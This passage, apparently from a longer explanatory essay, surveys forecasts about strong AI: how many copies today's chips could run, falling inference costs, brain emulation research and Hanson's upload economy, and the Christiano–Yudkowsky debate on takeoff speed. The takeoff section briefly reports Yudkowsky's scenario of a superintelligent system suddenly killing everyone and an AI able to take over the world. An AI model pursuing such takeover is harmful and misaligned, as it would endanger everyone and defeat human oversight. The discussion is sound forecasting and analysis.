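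The number of tokens in a day's work is much less certain. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which implies about 80 million digital workers. But a token of human thought may not be equivalent to a token from GPT-5. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which assumes that a digital worker needs as much computation as a human brain, gives about 100,000 workers for the same chips.

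Chan and colleagues' central figure is about three times the Epoch AI median, a small difference given how wide both ranges are. More seriously, they count the tokens models produce while working on research tasks, which may be fewer than a model would need to match an expert. Current models cannot do some parts of the expert's job however many tokens they use. The estimate also uses all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, which now serves its customers. If OpenAI kept 90% of that capacity for customers, the central figure would fall to 2 million.

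About 2.3 million copies could do the work of 20 million researchers if each generated 50 tokens a second around the clock. Each copy would then produce about 4.3 million tokens a day, or almost nine researcher-days of work.

All these figures assume that an AI system needs as much computation for each day of work as it does today. If an expert-level system needed more, because it was larger or reasoned for longer, the workforce would shrink in proportion.

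| Running cost compared with today's models | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2 million | 20 million | 200 million |
| 100 times higher | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2 million |
| 10,000 times higher | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

At 100 times today's cost, even the low estimate exceeds the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies employ. At 10,000 times, the central estimate is about the size of one company's existing research staff, so the first strong AI would enlarge the workforce about as much as a round of hiring would.

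### Ability bought at the moment of use

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Ord gave a reason to expect high running costs. A developer can make a model more capable by spending more on training or by letting the finished model use more computation on each task. OpenAI's o1, announced in 2024, did better on a hard mathematics test the longer it reasoned. The developer pays for training once, however many copies it runs, but the extra reasoning adds to the cost of every task.

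If developers reach human level by using 100 times more inference compute rather than better training, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. Each further tenfold increase in inference compute may raise the running cost by up to ten times. Ord concluded that the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. He saw an advantage in this, because safety researchers could study such systems, and governments could see them demonstrated, before the systems transformed society.

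The extra computation could also make copies slower instead of fewer. A model that reasons in one long chain takes longer to answer, while one that makes many attempts in parallel uses more chips. Ord notes that the work done per day falls by the same amount either way. He cites an estimate by Amodei that AI systems already work at 10 to 100 times human speed. A hundredfold slowdown would reduce that to between 0.1 and 1 times human speed.

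In one demonstration, OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much inference compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. That makes the bottom row of the table conceivable, but Ord says that the gains from extra inference often level off after a few tenfold increases. A developer that needed a factor of 10,000 might find that the last hundredfold increase added little, and go back to improving the model.

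Some evidence suggests that the best performance is becoming expensive. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord used a METR chart to work out what models cost per hour of work, counting the hours a person would need for the same task. At the task lengths where each model was cheapest, the cost ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Costs were much higher near the limit of what each model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks at its full time horizon of an hour and a half.

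A model fails half the time at that limit, so each usable result would cost at least twice as much. However, the costs of OpenAI's models were still METR's estimates, which Ord suspected were several times too high, and the chart covered only a few models. Denain, Ho and Sevilla estimated that an hour-long task costs $1 to $10 with GPT-5 and $50 to $100 with an engineer. The data are therefore better evidence that costs climb steeply near a model's limit than that AI labour has become more expensive than human labour.

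### How long a high price would last

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's argument but disputes how long inference costs would remain a burden. Ord compared two ways of improving o1's mathematics score. Using 100 times more inference compute raised it from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts, raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Epoch AI agrees that inference often looks like better value, but warns that the comparison rests on a few points on a chart whose horizontal axis has no numbers. Its main objection is that the price of any fixed level of ability falls quickly after a model first reaches it.

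The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year, according to a rough estimate by Epoch AI. On FrontierMath, for example, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million to match that score in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months, or about five over a full year at the same rate. If the cost fell tenfold each year, a job that cost $50,000 when an AI could first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

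The price is falling partly because developers train small models to imitate the outputs of large ones (distillation), teach models to reason in fewer words, and improve both the software that runs the models and the chips. But distilled models are often brittle, and they do unusually well on benchmarks compared with other work, so the trend may overstate how fast the price of a dependable researcher would fall. Models below a certain size may also be unable to work well as general agents, however developers train them.

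These rates give a sense of how long the first strong AI might stay scarce. If it initially cost 100 times as much as a human researcher, its price would match a human salary after two years if it fell tenfold a year, and after just under three years if it fell fivefold a year.

Falling prices can overstate how many more copies a developer could run on its existing chips, because prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper or profit margins shrink. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove both effects and found that efficiency improved about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts that estimate and attributes most of the improvement to distillation. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in the number of copies would take a little over four years.

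Chan and colleagues are more optimistic. They expect the current pace of efficiency gains to multiply a fully automated workforce by 100 within "months or years", and cite research in which the price of a given ability fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the ability. At those rates, a hundredfold fall would take between about eight months and two years. They acknowledge that cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall in price. Epoch AI, which produced the price data, now calls them poor evidence on this question because they leave out reasoning models and may reflect developers' efforts to do well on particular benchmarks.

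Ord had already allowed in December 2025 that people might only have to wait for prices to fall. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he argued that METR's time horizons might keep rising partly because companies were spending more on inference, and predicted that AI progress would slow appreciably from 2027. He did not address the price figures in Epoch AI's analysis, which came out the same month, but he thought that benchmarks had become less representative of other work, since reinforcement learning mostly improves skills whose results a computer can check. If he is right about that, price falls measured on mathematics problems are weak evidence about the price of research judgement. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a reply to his essays, counters that better algorithms and hardware still increase effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years, even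 if nobody finds a new way to scale.

Ord's argument largely applies to the day the first strong AI arrives, and Epoch AI's to the years that follow. If both are right, the first strong AI could initially be too expensive to replace many people but become plentiful within a few years. The developer could try to speed this up by using its few expensive copies to make the next ones cheaper. That could be worthwhile even if each copy cost more to run than a human salary, if the copies worked faster than people or the developer couldn't hire enough researchers.

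### A million copies are not a million researchers

Researcher-equivalents measure how much work is done, not how many different minds are doing it. Amodei expects that each of a million copies could act independently on an unrelated task. But copies of one model have the same knowledge and habits of thought, and tend to make the same mistakes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if a handful of companies each had one to three systems, with a million copies of each, there would be "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. He was worried about whose values would guide those decisions, but copies doing research would also amount to only a few distinct minds.

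Statistics can show how much shared mistakes matter. Suppose a developer asks n copies how promising an experiment is and averages their answers. If the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ, the average is only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a million copies and a correlation of 0.1, that comes to 10. Human researchers also share errors, because they read the same papers and attend the same conferences. But if the correlation between people were only 0.02, a thousand of them would be worth about 48 independent judges, nearly five times as many as the million copies. The correlations are invented, but the formula shows why adding copies soon stops improving a shared judgement.

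A million copies could be enormously useful for work that a manager can split into separate pieces, such as testing a long list of changes to a program, even if they occasionally made the same mistakes. They would be much less useful for choosing a research direction or checking one another's work, since a copy may overlook the same error that the first one made. Chan and colleagues also expect additional researchers to duplicate some of each other's work. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing and recombining work could cap progress even with millions of virtual researchers.

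A million copies of one model could also lack the variety of the scientific community that Hall thought unlimited self-improvement would require, however much work they did. A developer could create more variety by giving copies different instructions, training some of them further on different material or using several models. But it would also want the copies to pool what they learned, which would make them more alike. Denain, Ho and Sevilla think such pooling could let AI systems gather knowledge much faster than people do.

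## Brain emulation as a route to strong AI

Engineers might build the first strong AI by copying an existing brain rather than by developing language models further. The copy, called a brain emulation, would be a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal causal processes as well as its outputs. An accurate emulation of a competent engineer would be a strong AI by definition, since it could do any mental work she could.

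Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, borrowed the term from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run another's programs by imitating its low-level operations. They describe a brain as a state x that changes from moment to moment under a rule f, depending on the input I, and produces an output O through a second rule g:

x(t + 1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t)).

A model with its own rules F and G is a simulation if its outputs match the brain's to within some tolerance. It is an emulation if F also matches the brain's rule f, apart from the labels on the states. Brains are probably chaotic, so even an excellent copy would drift from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's random noise. The emulated engineer might then say something different from the original, but it would be something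 the original could have said.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model trained on someone's diary as an example of a simulation rather than an emulation. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it did not.

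### From a living brain to a running model

The work begins with recording a living animal's brain activity. In calcium imaging, researchers give neurons a fluorescent indicator that brightens when the cell is active, and film them through a microscope. They can follow many thousands of neurons, but the method is usually too slow to detect single spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which most neurons signal. Electrodes can detect single spikes, but only from hundreds to a few thousand cells at a time. Researchers can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light to test how they affect other neurons.

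The next step, mapping the wiring, destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from section to section and marks the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. People then correct the software's mistakes. The resulting wiring diagram is called a connectome.

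Modellers give each neuron in the connectome an equation. In the simple leaky integrate-and-fire model, incoming signals push the neuron's voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards its resting value, and the neuron fires if it crosses a threshold. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments and track the ion channels in each. The connectome shows which neurons affect which, and the recordings help modellers set how strongly and how fast they do so. Modellers hold back some recordings to test the model.

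The finished model also needs a body, robotic or simulated, because what an animal does changes what it senses next. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a convincing virtual world for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second, a tiny fraction of what they expected the brain to need.

Emulating a brain does not require knowing how it produces thought. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compared it to moving a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as she understands the language it is written in.

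### How the level of detail moves the date

Brain emulation is feasible only if details below some level can be ignored, a property Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Computers have this property, so a programmer can emulate one by reproducing its bits without reproducing the current in every transistor. Emulation will not work if brains instead resemble turbulent fluids, in which small eddies keep affecting large ones.

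"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap", which grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, lists eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be emulated. For most of them, it estimates the computing power needed to emulate a human brain in real time and the earliest year in which $1 million would buy it.

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP per second | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, ordinary-computer trend |
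|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Single neurons and their spikes | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of transmitters and other chemicals | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 8 | Also proteins and the states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 |
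| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

The level 5 figure of 10^22 operations a second is the product of 10^15 compartments, 1,000 operations per compartment in each time step, and 10,000 time steps a second. The dates follow from the assumption that a dollar buys ten times as much computation every 3.7 years for supercomputers or every 6.4 years for ordinary computers. Level 5 needs 10,000 times as much computation as level 4, which is four tenfold increases, so it arrives about 15 years later with supercomputers or 26 years later with ordinary computers. A project with $1 billion to spend could start 11 or 19 years sooner, respectively.

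In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two thought it might need level 8 or 9, at least at first. Even within the majority's range, the dates run from 2019 to 2087, and they cover only hardware, not scanning. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century.

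The supercomputer trend has already proved too optimistic. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's chips imply about 2.4 × 10^14 operations a second for each H100. Running a brain at level 4 would take about 4,000 H100s, which $1 million would buy only if they cost about $240 each, but they sell for tens of thousands of dollars. The level 4 figure may also be too low, since the roadmap's own inputs (10^15 connections, 10 operations each, 1,000 steps a second) multiply to 10^19 operations a second.

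Newer estimates still differ. The website for the report *State of Brain Emulation 2025* also gives about 10^19 for a human brain. But for a mouse brain, the report gives about 10^14, while the website gives 5 to 10 × 10^15. At the report's rate per neuron, a human brain would need only about 10^17.

Matching what a brain can do might take much less computation than copying how it does it. An investigation for Open Philanthropy considered several ways to estimate how much computation the brain's tasks require. One is to model the brain's mechanisms in only as much detail as the tasks need. Another is to start with the computation machines use to do the job of one part of the brain and scale it up to the whole brain. A third is to set an upper bound using the brain's energy budget and the physical limits on computing.

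In the 1980s and 1990s, Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. He worked out how many instructions a second a program needs to do the retina's job, multiplied by the size of the brain relative to the retina, and got about 10^14 instructions a second. Sandberg and Bostrom list this alongside estimates based on smaller parts: 10^23 from counting individual proteins as computing elements, and 10^28 from counting the subunits of the cell's internal scaffolding. The low estimates are relevant to an AI that only has to be as able as a person, but copying a particular person may require the computing power in the high estimates.

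### From worm to human

Nobody has yet recorded a whole brain (more than 90% of its neurons at once) at single-neuron resolution. Zanichelli and colleagues found that this is true even of a worm with 300 neurons.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Neurons recorded individually at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, for about ten individuals | About 150 |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Imaged, with corrections under way | 70,000 to 80,000 |
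| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete, for a male and a female brain | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | Up to 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny samples in patients |

The most impressive model is of the fruit fly's brain, which has over 50 million synapses. Software traced the brain's wiring, and people spent 33 person-years correcting the result. Philip Shiu and colleagues then modeled about 127,400 of its neurons, using leaky integrate-and-fire equations and predictions of which neurons excite and which inhibit. They adjusted one number, the strength per synapse, which was the same throughout the brain, so that stimulating sugar-sensing neurons made a motor neuron for the fly's feeding tube fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

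With that number fixed, they stimulated other taste neurons in the model, or the neurons that sense movement of the antennae, and noted which cells responded. They also silenced cells in the model to see which ones feeding or grooming depended on. Experiments on real flies agreed with 91% of 164 such predictions. One new prediction was that a little-understood group of taste neurons suppresses feeding.

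This is good evidence that wiring reveals a lot about function, but it comes from two circuits that biologists already knew well. The model's neurons stay silent until something stimulates them, unlike real neurons, and the model has no body. It contains about 91% of the fly's neurons, enough to count as a whole brain under the report's 90% threshold but not under the 95% threshold on its website. Shiu is one of the report's authors and owns shares in Eon Systems, a brain emulation company.

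Other groups have simulated the fly's body. These simulated flies can walk, groom, fly and follow a scent around obstacles, though mostly under the control of ordinary artificial neural networks. In one simulation, a model based on the real wiring of the fly's visual system helps the fly follow another fly.

The worm is a more discouraging case. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, after fifteen years of work, and the OpenWorm project began an open simulation of the animal in 2011. The best model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, BAAIWorm (2024), has 136 neurons in a simulated body and reproduces one behaviour, zigzagging towards a chemical. Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity for about 20 seconds. By their own scaling trend, extending the predictions from about 20 time steps to the 180 they were aiming for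 would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can film most of the brain at once. One data set covers over 70,000 neurons in a single fish for two hours as the fish responds to moving patterns and flashes of light. But the recording has only about one frame a second, which is roughly a hundred times too slow for the fastest neurons. A map of the same fish's wiring should follow, which would give modellers both structure and activity from one vertebrate brain.

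A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and optical imaging can show single cells only in the top millimetre or so of its brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that no foreseeable technology will record all of its neurons at useful speed. Emulating a mouse, let alone a person, will therefore require working out how each neuron behaves from its shape and chemistry, which nobody can yet do. The researchers plan to learn the rules in worms, fish and flies, where they can check the answers, and then apply them to mammals.

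Mapping a mammal's wiring is more a matter of money. One project plans to image 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in five years, using two microscopes that each scan with 91 beams. Imaging the whole brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 of these machines, and the images would fill about an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes. The cost of mapping each neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall more than 8,000-fold further, compared with 165-fold over the past forty years.

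Better software could speed up brain emulation, since most of the cost of earlier projects was paying people to correct errors. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest AI tools make at least ten times fewer of the most important errors, which brings the cost of correction down to about that of imaging. But they estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

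### One person's abilities at the hardware's speed

If the first strong AI were a brain emulation, its ability would be much easier to predict. It would have all of one person's skills and memories on the first day, so it would not be superhuman at mathematics but hopeless at common sense. Its owner would presumably choose a very able person to scan, but its ability would still lie within the human range. Hanson expected uploads (his word for emulations) to stay much like ordinary people inside, because engineers who understood only the brain's smallest parts would not know how to improve the whole.

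Early emulations could work less well than the original brain. Hanson thought that an emulation with small errors, for instance in how hormones regulate emotion, would probably go mad or attempt suicide, and that a good one probably would too without some connection to the world. Even an accurate emulation might need time to learn to use an unfamiliar body.

Speed and price depend entirely on the hardware. OpenAI's chips in 2025 could perform about 1.2 × 10^20 operations a second. If they did nothing else, and if memory and the links between chips caused no delay, they could run the following:

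| Computation for one brain in real time (FLOP per second) | What the chips could run |
|---|---|
| 10^17 | About 1,200 people at normal speed |
| 10^19 | About 12 people at normal speed |
| 10^22 (level 5) | One person at 1/86 of normal speed |
| 10^25 (level 6) | One person, for about one second of experience a day |

Chan and colleagues estimated that roughly the same chips could do the work of 20 million researchers if language models reached expert level at today's running cost. On these figures, emulation would need far more chips than language models to do the same work. In practice, the chips would run fewer emulations than these figures suggest, because each one needs so much memory. The website for the 2025 report puts the memory for a human brain at 1 to 3 million gigabytes, and the largest chip that Zanichelli and colleagues mention holds 288 gigabytes, so storing one person would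 take 3,500 to 10,000 chips. They consider memory and the connections between chips, not raw processing power, to be the main hardware limits for emulating mammals.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected early emulations to run close to real time. In *Corporate Uploads Take Over*, a mailing-list post, Hanson (2000) quoted a correspondent who thought they would run slowly on computers that filled a large room, so nobody would suddenly have thousands of copies. That seems right if the first emulation succeeds as soon as someone can afford one.

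Two things could end the scarcity abruptly. Scanning might be the last problem that researchers solve, in which case cheap hardware would already be available. Or the first emulation might include more detail than it needs, because, as Sandberg and Bostrom point out, early emulators may not know which details they can leave out. If the first success came at level 6 and researchers then found that level 4 was enough, the same chips could run ten million times as many emulations.

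### Hanson's economy of copied workers

Hanson's 1994 essay is about what would happen once emulations were cheap enough to hire. He assumed that human-level software would be so difficult to write that computers would match the brain's power before anyone managed it. Human labour would then still be valuable when the first uploads appeared, and supplying more of it would be very profitable. Hanson (2000) argued that most of the first uploads would be corporate projects for this reason, and that they would have an advantage over later ones.

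His main example is a contract lawyer who has become an upload, so her mind and training can be copied. She doesn't especially want copies of herself, but she will agree to one if she expects its life to be worth living. Suppose, with invented numbers, that contract lawyers earn $150,000 a year, an upload's hardware and power cost $40,000 a year, and she would be content with another $10,000. Any wage above $50,000 then justifies another copy, which can borrow to buy its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. Copying continues until the wage falls to about $50,000. If the cost of hardware and power then halves, the wage falls to about $30,000.

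If even one contract lawyer agrees to be copied, those who refuse will have to compete with her copies, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers will end up being the same person. The change would come more slowly to trades in which no upload has experience, because an upload would first have to learn the trade. A lender could pay for the training and recover the cost from the copies. Total wealth would rise while wages fell, so people could do well if they owned property or shares, but not if they lived on their wages. Hanson expected evolution to reinforce the trend, since uploads who liked making copies of themselves would soon outnumber those who did not.

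The same process would select for ability. An employer hiring a thousand researchers today has to accept the thousandth-best applicant, but a thousand uploads could all be copies of the best one, who would be trained only once, before copying. Hanson allowed that the copies' lack of variety might be a disadvantage in creative work.

Uploads could also run fast. Assuming very advanced molecular computers and a brain that needs 10^15 instructions a second, Hanson calculated that an upload in a body 7 millimetres tall could live about 260 times faster than a person, experiencing a year in about 34 hours. He did not expect such speeds at first, because most jobs involve learning from colleagues and managing physical processes that run at an ordinary pace. Faster hardware would pay for itself once whole communities of uploads agreed on a speed. Minds might also wear out after a few hundred or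 thousand years of experience, and employers would then have to go back to a younger backup.

Ordinary population growth is slow because children take twenty years to raise, but the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories made brains and bodies for them, if someone would pay. In his later book *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson guessed that an economy of emulations might double in size every month or so. He based this partly on history. He estimated that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people were foragers, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and about 67 times faster with industry. Another change of that size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to somewhere between three weeks and three months.

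Two past transitions are very little to extrapolate from, and they would support the same forecast for any technology that came next. Finney (2004), in *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, noted that Hanson had also argued the opposite in another essay. There, Hanson concluded that the world economy is slow to absorb even something as widely useful as the computer, so a single new technology was unlikely to bring very high growth quickly.

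The 1994 essay suggests a way to reconcile the two. Computers help a workforce that grows slowly, whereas uploads would be additional, already trained workers, so they would remove the labour shortage that holds back other inventions. That explains why growth might speed up a lot, but not why it should reach a doubling every month, which would require mines, power stations and chip factories to double just as fast.

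Early in a takeoff, copying and speeding up emulated brains would produce more and faster human thought, but not a superhuman kind of thought. To go further, the copies would have to learn how to improve an emulated brain or design a different kind of AI.

### Whether the wiring is enough

Many neuroscientists doubt that a wiring diagram contains enough information to emulate a brain, and research on the worm supports their doubt. A team led by Francesco Randi stimulated neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded the effect on other neurons, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently than the wiring diagram suggests, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included neuropeptides, the main family of these chemicals.

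Correct behaviour is also weak evidence that a model works like the brain, because different settings of its neurons and synapses can produce much the same activity. The Blue Brain Project, which modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex, had to guess most of the connections based on which cells lay close together. The model's activity resembled that of real tissue, but critics replied that this did not show the wiring was right.

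The fly model is the best answer so far, because it made good predictions from wiring, transmitter types and one adjustable number. The worm may also be unusually hard to model. Most of its neurons are thought to use graded signals instead of spikes, and it relies heavily on chemicals outside the synapses. Newer methods could supply some of the missing information for larger brains. For example, expansion microscopy swells the tissue until synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope, and lets researchers label the proteins in them.

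Learning is a harder test than feeding or grooming. The fly model's synapses have fixed strengths, so it cannot remember anything. A human emulation with the same limitation might answer questions about contract law but could not keep track of a case. Hanson's economy needs workers who can learn a job. Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation as successful only if it has the full human capacity to learn. If learning depends on proteins inside each synapse, the required detail could rise from level 4 to level 7 or 8, which would add about 30 to 60 years to the roadmap's dates.

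### What might arrive first

Emulation research could produce a brain-inspired AI first, even if emulation would eventually work. Someone who understood how a piece of cortex learns could build and train a machine on the same principle, leaving out whatever seemed unnecessary, without scanning an entire brain. Bostrom raised this possibility in *Superintelligence* as a reason for caution about promoting emulation research. Such an AI would lack the main attraction of an emulation, which is that people already know roughly what a human mind is like. Its abilities could be as uneven as a language model's.

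Sandberg and Bostrom reply that researchers could list every part of the brain and know how each behaves without understanding how the parts together produce thought. That understanding might come only after the first emulation, when researchers could experiment on it freely. But Sandberg and Bostrom admit that emulation requires a broad understanding of low-level processes and some understanding of higher-level ones, if only to decide what to measure and whether the model works. They also list AI among the likely uses of partial results. The plan in the 2025 report requires more understanding, because it depends on discovering general rules that connect a neuron's structure to its function, which are the rules a designer of brain-inspired AI would want.

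Machine learning is the more immediate competitor. Hanson's conclusions depend on the condition in his section heading, "If A.I. Is Hard". In 1994 it was reasonable to expect hardware to advance faster than software. Since then, language models have advanced much further than brain models, which have only reached the fly. Emulation would now have to get from a fly brain to a human brain, which has about 600,000 times as many neurons, before language models or their successors acquired the skills they still lack. That could happen if machine learning stalls for decades, but little in the current state of either field suggests that it will.

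Strong AI could then make emulation arrive sooner by automating the rest of the tracing and helping to infer how neurons behave from their structure. But the emulated lawyer would enter a different market from the one Hanson described, because her competitors would be AI systems. If they could do her job with a thousandth of the computation, employers would not hire her at any wage that covered the cost of her hardware.

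## Whether strong AI arrives suddenly or gradually

Strong AI could arrive suddenly, as a system far more capable than any before it, or gradually, as the next in a long series of systems, each slightly better than the last. If it arrived gradually, people would have time to study weaker versions before the strongest one existed.

A discontinuity is a sudden jump in progress that would have taken many years on the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If an invention brings it to 800 now, that is 100 years of progress in five years, or a discontinuity of 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least 100.

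The size of a jump depends on the shape of the earlier trend. If the same technology had been growing by 5% a year, it would have reached 800 in just under six years, so the invention would be only about a year early. Progress can also speed up without a jump. A technology that went from gaining two units a year to gaining six would be 40 units ahead of its old trend after ten years, which is 20 years of progress at the old rate.

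### The case for a leap

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published "Takeoff speeds", an essay arguing that AI would transform the world gradually. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this at length in writing. Yudkowsky argued that the change would be sudden, as he had against Robin Hanson in 2008.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that a system with most of the ingredients of strong AI need not have most of its abilities. It might have 19 of the 20 necessary insights and be nowhere near 95% as useful. The Wright brothers' early prototypes, for example, were not just slower versions of their first successful aircraft. AlphaGo contained little that was new, yet it broke the trend in computer Go. A single missing insight could therefore separate many limited systems from one that can learn almost anything.

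Yudkowsky also expected self-improvement to have thresholds. Like Turing, he used the analogy of a nuclear pile near its critical size, where a tiny change determines whether the reaction dies out or grows. He thought an AI that was mediocre at improving itself might therefore come only a month, or even an hour, before one that was great at it.

He gives the human brain as an example of a threshold in generality. It evolved for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, yet it was general enough to build nuclear reactors. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so he inferred, as Hall had, that a small change to a chimpanzee-like design can open up many fields at once. An AI developer who found a similar change could run the new design on 100 times as many chips.

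Rules and institutions might also limit the effect of weaker AI. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time if approval takes months. Yudkowsky therefore expected the world economy to keep growing at about its usual rate until a superintelligent system suddenly killed everyone.

### The case for small steps

Christiano bases his argument on two claims: a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, and a slightly worse strong AI would have almost as large an effect. Investors therefore have a reason to fund the worse version first. If a company could raise $10 billion to train an AI capable of taking over the world, someone could have raised $5 billion six months earlier, trained a less capable AI that transformed the world, and collected six months of enormous profits.

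He attributed AlphaGo's rapid progress to how little anyone had spent on computer Go before. Individual programmers had done much of the work until a large team at DeepMind entered the field, and fast progress is easier where few people have tried. Strong AI, by contrast, would come from an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars.

Yudkowsky replied that no earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's value. But he was comparing single companies, while Christiano's claim is about a whole industry. Yudkowsky conceded that industries sometimes make money before their greatest invention, though he thought this would not prevent a disaster at the end.

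A gradual arrival can still be very fast. Christiano imagined AI doubling the speed of AI research, doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, compared this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

Christiano's test of a slow takeoff was that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A calculation in the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how close slow and fast takeoffs can be by this test. It assumes that AI output adds to human output and triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, because the total then rises from 2 to 4 times human output. In the four years before that, AI grows from about 1% to 100% of human output, which nearly doubles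 the total. Ordinary human growth supplies the rest, so the takeoff counts as slow.

If AI output instead grew tenfold a year, total output would double in the year AI went from 12.5% to 125% of human output, with no four-year doubling before it. A comment in the same discussion, apparently by Christiano, raises his probability of a fast takeoff by this test from 30% to 40–50%.

### Human evolution as evidence

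The change from ape to human is the strongest evidence for a leap, because it is the only known case in which human-level general intelligence appeared. Christiano replied that natural selection had not been favouring the things humans now do. A chimpanzee gains little from being slightly better at science, so there may have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at it but that selection never favoured. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they should find such changes while their systems are still weak.

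*Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) attributes humans' advantage over chimpanzees to symbolic language, social learning and cooperation. This fits the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, which emphasizes culture. Language models already use language and have learned from much of what people have written, so they may have had that advantage for years.

The post *Continuing the takeoffs debate* finds Christiano's reply plausible but incomplete, because culture may have become useful suddenly regardless of what evolution was selecting for. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes along a chain of about ten people before someone gets it wrong. At 95% the chain is about 20 people long, and at 99% it is about 100. Small improvements in copying can therefore greatly increase how much knowledge a group keeps. Similarly, some AI skills might become valuable only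 when other skills are good enough, even if developers were working on all of them from the start.

Developers can also overlook simple ideas. AI researchers neglected neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. The post gives rough odds of 50% that simple changes would have made animals such as chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and 30% that developers will keep pursuing every simple and powerful change to their AIs. Christiano's argument depends on both being true, and the probability of that would be 15% if the two were independent.

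Tom Davidson considered a version of the evolution argument that avoids Christiano's reply. In this version, evolution selects for speed, produces cheetahs and falcons, and then happens to produce humans, who run slowly but invent cars and rockets. Humans would then be a leap in the trait that evolution was selecting for. Davidson gave this argument some weight, but noted that it is a single case and that nobody has seen evolution select for technology in this way. He estimated about a 6% chance of a jump worth more than ten years of progress somewhere around the human range.

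### Jumps in the history of technology

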